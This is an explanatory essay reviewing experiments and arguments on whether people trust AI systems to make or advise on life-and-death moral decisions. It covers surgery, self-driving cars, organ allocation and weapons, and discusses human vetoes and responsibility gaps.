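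Some experts did think that decisions about killing called for gut feeling, empathy or intuition, which the cars do not have. But one of them also said that a machine with a moral compass would be "just weird", which is close to the unease that Bigman and Gray suggested to explain the results of Study 8. If this reaction is common, developers will not solve the problem by giving the machine a warmer voice, because people may object to it both for lacking feelings and for appearing to have them.

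Other objections had little to do with feeling. Some experts disliked the idea that every car would make the same choice, whereas human drivers differ. Replacing many people with one system would remove that variety, but if one choice is clearly better, it is hard to see why some cars should make the worse one. Six experts worried that nobody could trace how a car had reached its decision. A few of those open to machine decisions made transparency a condition of accepting them, and others wanted a person to approve the rules or be able to take over.

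Several experts preferred the machine, arguing that a driver with a fraction of a second to react can only act on reflex, while a car with better sensors could make a real decision. One expert thought this greater forethought meant that cars should meet a higher standard than drivers. Another thought a programmed choice to kill involves a form of intent that a panicked swerve does not. Deciding in advance can therefore also make a death harder to excuse. One participant suggested that bereaved families might find it easier to accept a death with no "face to blame", but Milford and colleagues did not ask any families.

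The interviews show which reasons experts give but not how common those reasons are. Participants spoke freely, so someone who did not mention empathy might still have agreed that it mattered. Nearly all the interviews also took place before the current generation of AI systems.

### Has familiarity with AI changed the answer?

Bigman and Gray's participants had never used a chatbot that could discuss a moral problem at length. People who use one every day might see more thought or feeling in a machine and be more willing to let it decide. These perceptions can change. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports earlier research in which just imagining people being kind to a robot led participants to attribute more mind to it.

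But people still do not seem to think AI systems can feel. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities, and they generally rated the AIs low to moderate on agency and low on experience. Their ratings also differed between kinds of AI, so a result for a supercomputer called CompNet may not apply to a familiar chatbot.

The experiments by Dong and colleagues give limited evidence about familiarity. More than half of their participants said they had experience of fully self-driving vehicles, yet the human driver still scored well above the AI, and this experience did not predict whether someone's rating fell after the choice. But the experiments did not test whether familiar users were more accepting to begin with, and experience of an automated car is different from experience of a chatbot. A better test would repeat Bigman and Gray's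 surgery and parole studies with an LLM that participants know by name, and compare frequent users with people who rarely use one. Frequent users might have been more favourable to AI before they started, so researchers would ideally assign some people to use the system for several months.

The most favourable recent result for machines comes from a different kind of task, upholding moral rules that somebody else has already set. An AI in this role might check a clothing company's suppliers against a ban on forced labour, without deciding whether forced labour is wrong. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which participants evaluated an AI in such a role more positively than a human, apparently because they thought it had no ulterior motives. The studies concerned companies and consumers, so they do not show that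 people would accept an AI applying agreed rules to transplants or drone strikes. But they show that a perceived lack of human desires can count in a machine's favour. This may help to explain why Dong's participants turned against the driver who saved himself but not against the AI that made the same choice, since only the driver stood to save his own life.

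## Separating distrust of the machine from disagreement with its reasoning

A patient's daughter who rejects an AI's recommendation to withdraw treatment may distrust AI, or she may think the recommendation is wrong no matter who makes it. Bigman and Gray's results show that people object to machines making moral decisions, but not how that objection compares with disagreement over the reasoning. Outside the laboratory, the two are usually hard to separate, because people who know an answer came from an AI are also reading the sort of answer that AIs give.

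### Varying the label and the advice independently

Researchers use a source label to tell participants, truthfully or not, whether a judgement came from a human or a machine. To separate the label's effect from that of the advice, they write two pieces of advice, attach each label to each piece, and randomly assign participants to the combinations. The table gives invented results for a case in which killing one person would save five, with average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

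| Invented example | Label: human | Label: AI | Label effect (human − AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: do not kill the one | 5.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Advice: kill the one | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Content effect (do not kill − kill) | 0.8 | 0.8 | |

The advice is the same word for word within a row, so the difference of 0.5 points comes from the label. The difference of 0.8 points within a column comes from the advice, because the label is the same. In this example, people care more about what the advisor recommends than about whether it is a machine.

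The label effect may differ between the two rows. If the AI that recommended killing had scored 3.4 instead of 3.9, the label would have lowered the score by 1.0 points for that advice but by only 0.5 for the other. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. Here it would mean that people particularly dislike a machine recommending a sacrifice, as one might expect if they think of machines as cold calculators.

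### Identical advice, less trust

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, used this design to study artificial moral advisors, AI systems that give people moral advice but leave the decision to them. In their first study, 1,008 participants in the United Kingdom read about either human experts with extensive training or AI advisors that used the latest machine learning.

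Each participant saw two dilemmas. In one, killing was the means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding with it. In the other, the death was a side effect, such as when diverting poisonous gas away from a group of patients and into a room with one person in it. One advisor recommended the sacrifice for the greater good. A different advisor, in the other dilemma, rejected it, saying that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Participants gave their own view before reading the advice and rated the advisor's trustworthiness afterwards.

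Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, both on the advice they gave and on other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. The next table shows trust in standard deviations, relative to an AI that recommends killing as a means. The figures are sums of the paper's coefficients and assume that this AI was the baseline, which fits the paper's significance tests.

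| Dilemma | Advice | AI | Human | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing as a means | Sacrifice | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Killing as a means | Do not sacrifice | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Death as a side effect | Sacrifice | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Death as a side effect | Do not sacrifice | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The label effect averages 0.31 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of a human advisor would be higher than a random rating of an AI advisor about 59% of the time. The equivalent figure for Bigman and Gray's ratings of human drivers and driving programs was 87%. People may object less to a machine that advises than to one that decides, although the two experiments also differed in country, year and what participants rated.

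The effect of the AI label on trust did not differ significantly between advice to accept the sacrifice and advice to reject it (p = .059), so the data do not support the idea that people especially dislike a calculating machine. If anything, the AI lost more trust when it rejected the sacrifice. The comparison was also with a human expert, and the result might have been different with a non-expert, such as a neighbour.

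### How much of the distrust is disagreement?

The advice affected trust about as much as the label did, but the direction of its effect depended on the dilemma. In the side-effect cases, about 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice, and participants placed more trust in the advisor who recommended it. Opinion on killing as a means was almost evenly divided, with 42% in favour and 46% against, and participants placed less trust in the advisor who recommended it.

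Myers and Everett therefore adjusted for how far each participant agreed with the advice. Agreement strongly predicted trust, but participants still trusted advisers slightly less for recommending the sacrifice, and this effect now appeared in both kinds of dilemma. The AI label also still lowered trust. The adjustment may not have removed all the influence of disagreement, because a single rating from 1 to 7 only roughly measures how strongly someone holds a moral view.

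Their second study, with 1,030 participants, compared the dilemmas about killing as a means with dilemmas about impartiality. In one of the impartiality dilemmas, an engineer has planned to spend a week building houses for charity and must decide whether to spend it with her lonely, housebound mother instead. A utilitarian advisor would tell her to build the houses. Participants again trusted AI advisors less than human ones (standardised coefficient 0.29), and they trusted utilitarian advisors less than non-utilitarian ones in both kinds of dilemma (0.42).

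After the adjustment for agreement, the penalty for utilitarian advice disappeared in the dilemmas about impartiality. (The paper's table lists a large F statistic for this effect with a p-value of .861. They cannot both be right, but the coefficient of −0.03 supports the p-value.) Most participants simply thought that Janet should look after her mother. In the dilemmas about killing, a penalty remained, but it was larger for human advisors than for AIs, the opposite of what we would expect if people distrusted AIs for seeming cold. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI might be useful for raising options worth considering that a human advisor would avoid mentioning for fear of the social consequences.

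### Why readiness to sacrifice costs trust

A common explanation is partner choice, the idea that people judge one another as potential cooperation partners. Someone who thinks killing is always wrong will not kill you, but someone who would smother a baby to save a group might sacrifice you too if that would save enough people. Even a person who agrees with the sacrifice therefore has a reason to be wary of whoever recommends it, which would explain why the penalty remains after adjusting for agreement.

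Myers and Everett cite earlier research on human judges of dilemmas that fits this account. Utilitarians who said they found the decision very difficult lost less trust, perhaps because their reluctance showed some commitment to other people. In another study, people saw utilitarians as less moral and less predictable than deontologists, but utilitarians no longer seemed less moral when the researchers made them seem more predictable. People may therefore worry partly because they don't know whom a utilitarian would sacrifice next.

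Trust in a utilitarian also depends on their social role. In earlier experiments, participants judged people who put the general welfare ahead of their own family and friends to be worse friends but better political leaders. A study of 23,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic found that leaders lost trust by endorsing harm for the greater good but gained it by endorsing impartial help, such as sending medicine wherever it would do the most good. Myers and Everett thought that people might see an AI advisor as they see such a leader, but the advisor lost trust when it gave impartial advice. However, their dilemmas concerned a lonely mother and a donation to a child's guide dog, which are private matters. A system that allocates intensive-care beds has a role closer to a public official's, so people might want it to be impartial and still worry that it would give their own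 bed to someone else.

### Expecting a utilitarian machine

In the second study, participants were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did, which suggests they expected AI to be more utilitarian. Myers and Everett tested this expectation more directly with another 377 people. In the dilemma they used, an armed man will blow up a small company unless an employee called James kills a colleague, which would save the other five. One variation replaces James with Julie, which should not matter morally. Another raises the number of people saved to about 1,000, a change that might be morally relevant.

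Participants read the verdicts of four unlabelled advisors. One always recommended the killing, one never did, one changed its verdict only for the 1,000 lives, and one changed its verdict only for Julie. After rating how far they trusted each advisor, participants learned that at least one was an AI. Almost half (48.5%) picked the one that always recommended killing as the most likely AI, and 38.2% picked the one that never did as the most likely human. Random guessing would have given 25% for each.

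Myers and Everett think this expectation may partly explain why people dislike machines making moral decisions. If so, an AI should recover some trust when it turns out not to be utilitarian, but in the first study the label effect was no smaller when the AI rejected the sacrifice. They suggest this may be because participants saw good advice from an AI as a fluke. Agreeing with an advisor made people expect to agree again on a different problem, but less so when the advisor was an AI. Researchers could test this explanation by showing people one AI rejecting sacrifices in ten successive cases and checking whether the gap in trust closes.

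In the experiment about James, the advisor that changed its mind only for the 1,000 lives would do best on tests of moral competence. Yet participants trusted it less than the advisor that always refused to recommend killing, and about as much as the one that always recommended it. They agreed with it no less than with the one that always refused. A smaller experiment, with 189 people, also found more trust in the advisor that always refused. Training a model to win trust might therefore make it less responsive to moral considerations. People do at least penalise arbitrary changes, since they placed the least trust in the advisor that changed its mind only for Julie.

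### Judging the text without a label

Removing the label altogether shows how people react to the text alone. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults compared ten pairs of short answers about why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one answer in each pair, and a student on an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. Participants were not told that an AI was involved, and only seven guessed.

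Judging by the text alone, they preferred GPT-4's answers on most measures, including how virtuous, fair and trustworthy the writer seemed. GPT-4's lead was largest for intelligence and rationality, and neither writer was ahead on compassion. When people say that machines lack feeling, they are therefore probably relying more on their beliefs about machines than on anything missing from such answers.

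The preference was widespread but modest. On agreement, for example, GPT-4's average lead was 2.1, where a participant who chose it in every pair would have given it a lead of 10. That is about six choices for GPT-4 to four for the students, if nobody had chosen "no preference". Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80% of participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the version of the moral Turing test in which a machine only has to be judged no worse than a human, but failed the version in which it has to be indistinguishable from one.

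Students are not a demanding comparison, even though the researchers selected the best answers from a class of 68. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) set a higher standard and reported that people perceived a model's moral expertise as rivalling that of an expert ethicist. But readers' perceptions of expertise cannot show whose advice was better.

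Readers may also have been responding to polished writing. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that style explains the preference. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the styles. In a pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the researchers showed GPT-4 a sample reply by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times*. GPT-4 then answered dilemmas from the column, and participants compared how useful its advice was with how useful Appiah's was. The match can never be complete, because style and content overlap. An answer that names everyone a decision would affect sounds considerate, and it also contains more moral considerations than one that doesn't.

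### When people guess who wrote it

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people to judge answers and, at the same time, guess whether a person or a model wrote them. Qian works at Google DeepMind, and her co-authors at universities in Geneva and Paris. The study used 60 scenarios from Greene's research, including some with no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Thirty people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family gave a verdict and a reason for each. Another 230 people then read about 45 answers each, roughly half of them from a model. They said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reason, and earned a small bonus for every source they identified correctly.

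Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one. Long answers without typos or the word "I" made them suspect a machine. For a third set of answers, the researchers had a model shorten the older model's answers and add some typos. These answers were harder to detect, though participants still did better than chance.

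Participants had no overall preference for answers that humans had actually written. They agreed more with people on the non-moral questions and more with the models on "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge. But in all three kinds of scenario, they agreed less with answers they *believed* came from an AI. The difference was smallest in impersonal dilemmas (0.31 standard deviations) and largest in non-moral scenarios (0.67).

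Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, perhaps because people favour members of their own group. But the participants chose the labels themselves, so someone who disagreed with an answer, finding it stupid or heartless, may have labelled it as a machine's for that reason. Myers and Everett assigned their labels at random and still found a penalty for AI, so a real bias probably explains some of the difference, but Garcia and colleagues' experiment cannot show how much.

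The preference for AI answers in personal dilemmas is also weaker evidence than it seems. It was significant only for the newer model, which endorsed sacrifices in these dilemmas less often than people did. The measure of agreement combined the verdict and the reason, so participants may have preferred the model's verdicts and not its reasoning. For the older model, rewriting the answers removed a preference that had not been significant to begin with. The rewriting also cut each answer to a sentence or two, so it may have removed good reasons as well as polished wording.

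The wording of the reasons was related both to whether participants agreed with an answer and to whether they thought a machine wrote it. Words connected with costs and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. In the rewritten answers, participants also took words like "save" and "sacrificing" as signs of a machine, although the models in this experiment were no more utilitarian than the people. An answer that refers to the number of lives saved can therefore lose support because readers reject the calculation or because it makes them suspect an AI. The words themselves may not be the cause, since they appear most often in personal dilemmas, where people reject many of the proposed acts anyway. A better test would give readers the same verdict on the same case with two different justifications, only one of which relies on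 counting lives.

Garcia and colleagues collected their data in the spring of 2024 with models that were already old, and they warn that the detection rates may not apply to newer ones. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that in a general Turing test, suitably prompted models passed for human as often as people did. That test was not about morality, but if moral answers are now equally hard to identify, readers who penalise answers they suspect came from a machine will also penalise some written by people.

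### Warmth, competence and what is at stake

Trust also depends on how an AI talks. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Each participant spent about six minutes chatting with a bot about stress. Some got a warm, supportive bot that used emojis, and others got a formal, efficient one. The bot then gave its view on a moral dilemma that either did or did not involve a risk of death. It either accepted harming one person for a greater benefit or refused to do so.

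Style alone made little difference to whether participants thought the bot could make moral choices or feel concern for others. Its effect depended on the situation. When nobody's life was at risk, participants tended to see the warm bot as more capable of moral emotion and more trustworthy. In life-and-death cases, they attributed more moral agency and emotion to the competent bot, especially when it recommended the trade-off. Zhang suggests that people facing high stakes want careful reasons and a sense of accountability. This may help explain why an expressive voice did little to make people accept Bigman and Gray's computer, which was deciding on a life-threatening operation.

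Participants also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the bot when it accepted harm to one person to save others. Zhang thinks they may have seen concern for the people it would save where others would see calculation. This is compatible with the British results, since an advisor can seem caring and still be someone you would not trust with your own life. It also shows that people do not always find utilitarian advice cold. Every participant knew they were talking to a machine, so the experiment can explain differences between AIs but not the gap between AIs and humans.

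### Does a smarter machine seem more moral?

The label "AI" means different things to different people, and what they read can change what it means to them. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reported nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants on whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. In two pilot studies, some participants read experts who were optimistic about how intelligent AI would become, and others read pessimists. Those who read the optimists rated future AI as more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

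Two further pilots changed one quality at a time, to test whether people just assume that good qualities go together. Participants first rated an AI comparable to current ones, then read that a breakthrough had greatly increased either its intelligence or its morality. They rated the more intelligent AI as more moral and more dangerous, and the more moral AI as more trustworthy. From the whole project, Myers and Everett conclude that people infer from a machine's intelligence that it understands morality and wants to act morally.

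Many researchers in AI safety would reject the inference about motives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis in 2012, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but attribute this mainly to deliberate safety training. People who expect smart machines to be good may therefore be roughly right about today's products, mainly because of that training, but would be badly wrong about a powerful model without it.

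### What the label adds and what it hides

Little of the gap in trust between AI and human advisers seems to come from what their answers say. When people do not know who wrote a moral answer, they often like the AI's at least as much as a human's. When they dislike advice to kill someone for the greater good, they dislike it from humans too. Labelling advice as an AI's separately lowers trust, by about a third of a standard deviation for identical advice in Myers and Everett's first study. These findings come from short written answers to artificial cases, in which participants had nothing at stake.

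The label effect could be a penalty for the machine or a bonus for the human. Myers and Everett labelled every advisor, so their results fit either explanation. Garcia and colleagues cite advertising research in which people rated AI-written material higher than human work. Revealing the source narrowed this gap without lowering the ratings of the AI's material, which suggests a bonus for humans. Adding a group that sees the same advice with no label would show whether this is also true of moral advice, provided the researchers asked these participants who they thought had written it.

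Random labels do not entirely separate the machine from its reasoning either. A label changes how people read the words after it, so "think about the greater good" may sound like compassion from a doctor but like arithmetic from a computer. Readers given the same text may therefore be disagreeing with different arguments. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants to paraphrase the advisor's reasoning and compare the answers under the two labels.

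Trust also differs from influence. In a 2023 experiment that Myers and Everett describe, Krügel and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's advice on a trolley problem, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human advisor. The advice changed how acceptable people found the footbridge sacrifice, and to the same extent under both labels. Telling patients that an AI wrote a recommendation may therefore lower the trust they report without making them less likely to follow it.

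## Deciding what part a machine should have in a life-and-death decision

A hospital or an army can leave a machine out of a decision, use it as an adviser, let it decide unless a person vetoes the decision, or let it decide alone. If the person does nothing, an adviser's recommendation has no effect, but a decision subject to veto goes ahead, even if the person was just tired or busy. Calling a machine an adviser does not by itself limit its power, however, because people can follow a machine's advice while telling researchers that they distrust it.

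### Four roles in four settings

In surgery, a doctor usually has time to read a machine's estimate of the risks, examine the patient and talk to the family, so the machine is better used as an adviser. If nobody has tested its estimates on similar patients, leaving it out is safer. A surgeon's veto suits small decisions during an operation, such as a robotic arm's path around a blood vessel, because the surgeon can watch and stop the arm but could not approve each movement. The case for letting a machine decide alone is strongest in an emergency when no surgeon is within reach and the patient would otherwise go untreated.

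Computers already play a large role in organ allocation. In the United States, a computer ranks the patients for each donated kidney by a published formula, and the transplant team can decline the offer. People chose the formula in advance, so the computer has no discretion. A fixed formula treats similar patients alike and makes it harder for a surgeon to favour a friend. Letting an LLM choose between each pair of patients would lose that consistency, because the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested gave the most weight to different attributes. An LLM could still advise the committee that writes the formula, for instance by identifying a group of patients whom the formula disadvantages. Leaving machines out makes most sense for a patient whose circumstances the formula's designers did not anticipate.

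Nobody can veto a decision that a car makes in a fraction of a second, and a passenger who has been reading may need several seconds to understand what is happening. So either a human drives, perhaps with warnings from a machine, or the machine decides alone under rules people set beforehand. If self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers on the same roads, insisting on a human driver would mean more deaths. The case for letting a car decide alone is much weaker if nobody has compared it with human drivers in the conditions where it will operate.

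A warship may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, and the target is an object, so a navy has reason to let a machine fire while a sailor stands ready to stop it. Attacking people requires more than speed, because the law of war obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A machine could advise an officer by spotting civilians the officer has missed. One argument for letting it decide alone, made by Arkin, is that machines do not act from fear or frustration, but it would also have to judge how many civilian deaths a military gain could justify.

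### What makes people accept a machine

Most people seem to want a machine involved but not in charge. In their Study 7, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's risky operation. Sixty-four chose Dr Jones advised by HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone and 4 chose HealthComp alone. So 96 wanted the doctor to have the final say, and the 32 who chose him alone rejected even advice he could have ignored. Bigman and Gray call this study relatively inconclusive. It also didn't include an option in which HealthComp decided and Dr Jones could veto, so it provides little evidence about that arrangement.

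Study 9 tested whether skill affects which decider people prefer. In one version, 201 people chose between a doctor and a machine called HealthComp. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. The other 28% chose the doctor even though his failure rate was five times the machine's.

In the other version, each participant rated a single decider, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The success rate had no significant effect. HealthComp scored 2.63 for permissibility with a 95% success rate, while Dr Jones scored 2.94 with an average one, a gap just short of statistical significance (p = .067). Bigman and Gray conclude that a machine's expertise helps only when people compare it directly with a human's. But the two versions also asked different questions, and someone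 might pick the better of two surgeons and still doubt that a machine should make such decisions. In practice, a hospital that advertises a machine's 95% success rate may change few minds unless it prints the doctors' rate beside it.

People can also become more willing to use a machine once they see the advice it gives. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, published by Wharton School researchers in March 2026, tested this with 642 people and 20 dilemmas from the advice column *The Ethicist*. One group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to get advice from an AI such as ChatGPT, rather than from a human expert, in 27.4% of cases. A second group read GPT-4's advice and the columnist's, each correctly labelled, and preferred the AI's in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same advice without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7%.

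The researchers acknowledge that part of the rise of about 19 points between the first two groups may come from a change of question rather than from seeing the advice. The first group said which source they would prefer, while the second said which piece of advice was more useful. The seven-point drop from labelling the advice does not have this problem, because the second and third groups answered the same question about the same advice. Despite the overall rise, there were four dilemmas in which participants favoured the AI less after seeing its advice. These tended to be less emotional cases, such as one about moving unattended beach gear, in which the columnist gave clear directions and GPT-4 was more abstract.

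Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that the columnist, Kwame Anthony Appiah, attributes the result to the AI being persuasive and having found a "cultural average". If he is right, people may like such advice because it agrees with what most of them already think. Such agreement would be little help in an intensive-care unit where the family and the doctors disagree. The Wharton researchers also suggest that organisations might let people engage with an AI's arguments before revealing the source, though they recognise the risk of manipulation. A hospital that did this would win a family's agreement by withholding a fact that evidently matters to them.

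### How advice changes what people think is right

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) also found that, for everyday choices between self-interest and helping others, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found the LLM's advice equally persuasive.

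Whether this is worrying depends on why people accept the advice. Landes and colleagues distinguish between deferring to an adviser, which means taking the adviser's word as a reason to believe something, and weighing the adviser's reasons for oneself. A doctor who defers will be wrong whenever the machine is, but one who weighs the machine's reasons can notice a bad one and may understand the next case better.

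To find out which was happening, they had an LLM defend its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, although absurd ones seemed to make the advice less persuasive. In another of their experiments, an LLM that had earlier given poor, off-topic advice was as persuasive as one that had given good advice. People apparently check whether each answer looks acceptable but give little weight to the argument or the adviser's record. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, also found that they accepted moral advice without reasons as readily as reasoned advice. The same was true when the advice was attributed to a human, so the problem is not limited to machines. Advice of either kind may simply offer an easy way out of a dilemma.

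The influence can outlast the conversation. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from duties and one that argued from outcomes. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. To measure deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately, they used a method called process dissociation, which compares dilemmas where harming someone would serve the greater good with dilemmas where it would not. In the usual version,

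U = P(reject harm | no greater good) − P(reject harm | greater good)

D = P(reject harm | greater good) / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects harm in 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second has a utilitarian score U of 0.4, because the good outcome changes many of their answers. Their deontological score D is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A person can therefore score highly on both, which counting "push" and "do not push" answers would not show.

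Each group moved towards the principles of its LLM, with no significant change in the other inclination. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.73 in utilitarian inclination, down from 0.90 and 0.98. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the utilitarian LLM's group would still have had a higher utilitarian score than a random member of the other group about 70% of the time. Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their conclusions without adopting the principles behind them. But in a second experiment, the shifts carried over to opinions about social and political policies, which memory of particular dilemmas would not explain.

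Shorter conversations may have lasting effects too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the midpoint of the nine-point scale and raise those below it. For the acts whose ratings it tried to lower, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 about two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, the same direction the chatbot pushed them. Teng and colleagues say further checks ruled this out as the explanation, but the sample is small, and a larger study should push some ratings away from the middle.

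One field study of military decisions is more reassuring. *Robots in the moral loop* found that robot advisers influenced people's moral choices as effectively as human ones, but people often moved back towards their first preference when they heard different advice. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, each participant had heard one moral outlook defended through 20 dilemmas. Hearing a competing view may therefore limit an adviser's influence, but doctors who all consult the same system might not hear one.

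Updates to a model could also change its users' views. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If users adopt a model's outlook and developers train later models on what those users write, the users' views and the models' advice could reinforce each other, and hospitals could become more utilitarian without anyone having decided that they should.

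### When a veto is a real check

A veto works as a safeguard only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. Suppose that the machine makes the wrong choice in a share e of cases. The person catches and corrects a share c of those errors, but wrongly overturns a share w of the machine's correct choices. The final error rate is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

In an invented example, a machine has a 5% error rate, and a doctor who can veto its decisions corrects 40% of its errors but overturns 4% of its correct choices. The combined error rate is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 6.8%, so more patients suffer a wrong decision than if the machine had decided alone. If the doctor overturned only 1% of the correct choices, the rate would fall to about 4%. A veto over a very accurate machine therefore needs an overseer who intervenes rarely and for good reason.

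The available evidence suggests that people find it hard to catch an AI's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 46 of which it got right. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, and people most needed to disagree with it, the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

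Other studies have found actual harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. It also describes an experiment in which a risk score failed to improve people's decisions and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. Relying too much on a machine is called automation bias. According to the same work, overseers need to know that they may override the system, to have practised on cases where it is wrong, and to see how confident it is and why. They must also not be penalised if overriding it slows down the work. Few of these conditions hold for a night-shift doctor who has 30 recommendations to approve in an hour.

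*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that this focus on the doctor or judge leaves out the person whose life is at stake. A doctor may have the authority to reject a machine's recommendation while the patient has no way to question it. Patients and families often know things that are missing from the records, so letting them object could catch errors that both the machine and the doctor would miss.

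### Is the distrust a bias?

Those who think distrust of machines is a bias can point to the 28% of people who preferred a doctor with five times the machine's failure rate. If a hospital followed their preference, 20 more patients in every 100 would have a bad outcome. People also rate advice as less useful just because it is labelled "AI". In the Wharton study, participants could read each answer in full, so they don't seem to have needed the label to judge how useful the answer was.

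A label can still be relevant when people cannot check the advice. A family that hears "we recommend withdrawing treatment" cannot inspect the scans or the calculation, so they have to consider where the recommendation came from and what kinds of mistakes that source makes. A success rate also has limits, because it depends on people agreeing about what counts as success. It is reasonable to assume they agree about an operation to prevent paralysis, but not about a choice between two kidney patients, where one person may want to save the most years of life and another may want to put the longest-waiting patient first.

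Distrust is more clearly reasonable when the machine faces a new kind of case. A 95% success rate is measured on past patients, and models can fail when a case is unfamiliar or the relevant fact is hidden among others. Doctors also do worse with unfamiliar cases, so both should be tested on the same new ones. This reason for distrust should weaken as a machine passes such tests, and someone whose distrust stayed the same whatever the results would need a different reason.

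### Who can answer for the death?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised an objection to autonomous weapons that better performance would not remove. He argued that fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly take responsibility for each death. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who were trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could make such mistakes, and they could not predict everything it would learn. The officer who sent it left the choice of target to the weapon, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths, a problem now known as the responsibility gap.

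Critics reply that the officer is responsible for taking the risk. Someone who fires unguided rockets at a town does not choose which house they hit, but is still to blame for firing them. Sparrow answers that the more independent a weapon's choices are, the less fair it is to blame the officer for them. That is convincing if the officer had good evidence that the weapon was safe, but then the deaths may resemble those of patients who die in properly conducted operations, which people can regret without needing someone to blame. Institutions can also assign responsibility in advance. A hospital could agree to compensate families and name a consultant who must explain each decision to them and answer for it, although the families would still not have a decision-maker who feels remorse.

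Machines may make it easier to avoid blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants solved puzzles and then either used their own result or delegated the task to another person or an equally accurate algorithm. The outcome affected the payment of a third participant, who could then raise or lower the delegator's pay. When the task went badly, people punished delegators less if a machine had failed than if a human had. The stakes were only money, but the result suggests an administrator could protect themselves by letting a machine make the unpopular choices. Participants did not delegate to machines more often, perhaps because they did not expect the lighter punishment.

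Feier and colleagues also discuss the opposite danger, that a person becomes a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. A doctor who has a nominal veto but only ten seconds to use it would be in this position. Sparrow's argument therefore supports holding responsible whoever really controls the outcome, including the managers who chose the system and set the doctor's workload. It rules out letting a machine decide alone only if nobody with such control will answer for its decisions.

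### Being killed by something that cannot grasp a life's value

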